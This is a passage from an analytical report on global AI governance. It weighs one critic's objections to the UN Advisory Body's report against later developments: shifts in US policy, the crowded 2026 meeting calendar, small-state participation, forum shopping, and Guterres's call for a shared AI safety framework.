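That list supports his case less than it seems to. Sixteen of the 19 countries, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, already had at least one point in the Advisory Body's count. Only Brunei, Laos and Thailand were among the 118. An invitation to a G7 summit is also a poor substitute for membership, because guests can speak but cannot block or rewrite the text. Kerry showed that participation extended beyond the G7, which the Advisory Body had not denied, but he said little about the countries still left out.

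### Which objections still apply to the final report

The final report came out three weeks after Kerry's article and contained the same figures of seven and 118, so his objections to the count also apply to it. His objection to a UN standards exchange applies too, because the Advisory Body still wanted the exchange to evaluate other organisations' standards as well as list them.

His complaint that the draft never explained why AI needs global governance applies less to the final version. In it, the Advisory Body argued that developers draw minerals and data from all over the world, that general-purpose models cross borders, and that countries might compete by lowering safety standards. Readers may still doubt that these reasons justify a larger UN role.

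Kerry's fear of a UN "superstructure" also fits the final report less well. The Advisory Body wrote that the UN did not have to perform every function and that nobody had yet made the case for international monitoring and enforcement. It proposed a "light, agile" AI office to connect its other proposals. Governments created neither that office nor the standards exchange, so the larger UN role that worried Kerry has not happened.

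The two sides disagreed less about small groups than it might seem. The Advisory Body called selectivity "understandable at an early stage" of governance, when countries are still experimenting. It also acknowledged that other countries could join the OECD principles, the Hiroshima Process and the Council of Europe convention, but doubted that they would do so quickly enough. The two sides mainly disagree about when the early stage ends, and whether being able to join later can substitute for taking part from the start.

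Later events support the Advisory Body's view on that point. The Friends Group gained 17 members in its first 22 months, and the convention still lacks the ratifications it needs. But WAICO grew from 29 signatories to 37 in about two weeks, so open membership can work quickly when a body offers something excluded countries want.

Kerry was right that small groups move faster. The G7 finished its code just over five months after its leaders' instruction, while the General Assembly took almost 22 months to hold a Dialogue after agreeing to start one. But small groups can also reverse themselves quickly. Kerry cited President Biden's executive order on AI as an example of concrete results, and President Trump revoked it less than five months after Kerry's article appeared.

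### What happened when the United States stepped back

The change in US policy in 2025 was a good test of Kerry's argument about resilience. The Paris statement, the second Safety Report and the UN panel all went ahead without US support, and Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing network's exercises that year.

Other governments have started initiatives on the most capable models. By November 2026, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland to control frontier AI, according to Global Issues. Seventeen states and ten AI developers supported a separate call from a summit hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron.

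This is good evidence that the meetings and publications do not depend on one government to continue. The system's influence appears to depend more on the United States, because most of the leading developers are American and other governments cannot replace Washington's power to regulate them. A declaration by 32 states can put pressure on those companies but cannot compel them to delay a release.

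The United States also never left completely. It is still in the testing network and planned to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. Nobody knows how well the venues would work if it withdrew entirely, or if they lost the British and Japanese governments, which now do much of the organising.

### Can small delegations keep up?

The calendar has become crowded. In 2026 the main meetings included:

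- February: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- March: Hiroshima Friends Group, Tokyo
- May: Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, New York
- June: Pax Silica, Washington
- July: UN Dialogue, Geneva; testing network, Seoul; WAICO signing, Shanghai
- September: General Assembly's high-level week, New York
- November: special summit on AI safety, Bridgetown

Kenya belongs to groups that met in Geneva, Seoul and Shanghai in the same month. A large foreign ministry can send different specialists to each meeting, but a small one may have to choose which to attend, or send a diplomat who covers many other subjects.

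There is little direct evidence of how small delegations cope with so many venues. About half the members of the Friends Group attended its Tokyo meeting, and about 30 UN members sent nobody to the Geneva Dialogue. These figures are consistent with governments being overstretched, but they don't prove it. A government may stay away because it cannot afford the trip, has no one to send, or expects little from the meeting.

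Organisers have reduced the burden in some ways, such as holding meetings back to back or, in Bridgetown, letting people take part online. Small states can also be effective when they concentrate on one process. El Salvador, Saint Kitts and Nevis and Barbados have taken leading roles at UN meetings, where their diplomats already work together. These examples suggest that a small country loses more by having no say in the venues it chooses than by skipping others, but three cases are too few to establish this.

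### Do governments pick the venue that suits them?

When a government takes an issue to the body most likely to give it the result it wants, scholars of international relations call it forum shopping. The two largest AI powers, the United States and China, have gone further and built their own bodies, Pax Silica and WAICO respectively, although each also had reasons other than avoiding a rival venue.

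Most other governments seem to be joining several groups instead of choosing between them. Eight countries are on both the Friends Group and WAICO lists: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Serbia and Viet Nam. Joining both is easy because each group has few obligations for its members. Far fewer countries are in both WAICO and Pax Silica, probably because the United States and China compete more sharply over chips and minerals.

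There is no documented case of a government using one of these venues to escape a commitment it made in another, partly because the commitments are so weak that a government can ignore them without turning to another venue. Such forum shopping would become a more serious problem if one venue adopted demanding rules and another offered easier ones.

Speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026 show that governments still want different things from the system. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI, while South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would miss out on the technology's basic benefits. Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of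 gatekeeping". A limit agreed by a few countries that already have advanced AI could keep the others behind.

Two months later in Bridgetown, Guterres said that protections against AI's risks remained fragmented and that governments were too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He asked member states to develop, within a year, a shared framework for managing those risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, a task that governments had left out of the Dialogue.

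The proposal would not replace any existing venue. Gill described it as something countries could use to build their own safety systems, not as a treaty or regulation. The summit produced a call to action, not a negotiated agreement. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give more countries basic computing power. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to take up the framework.
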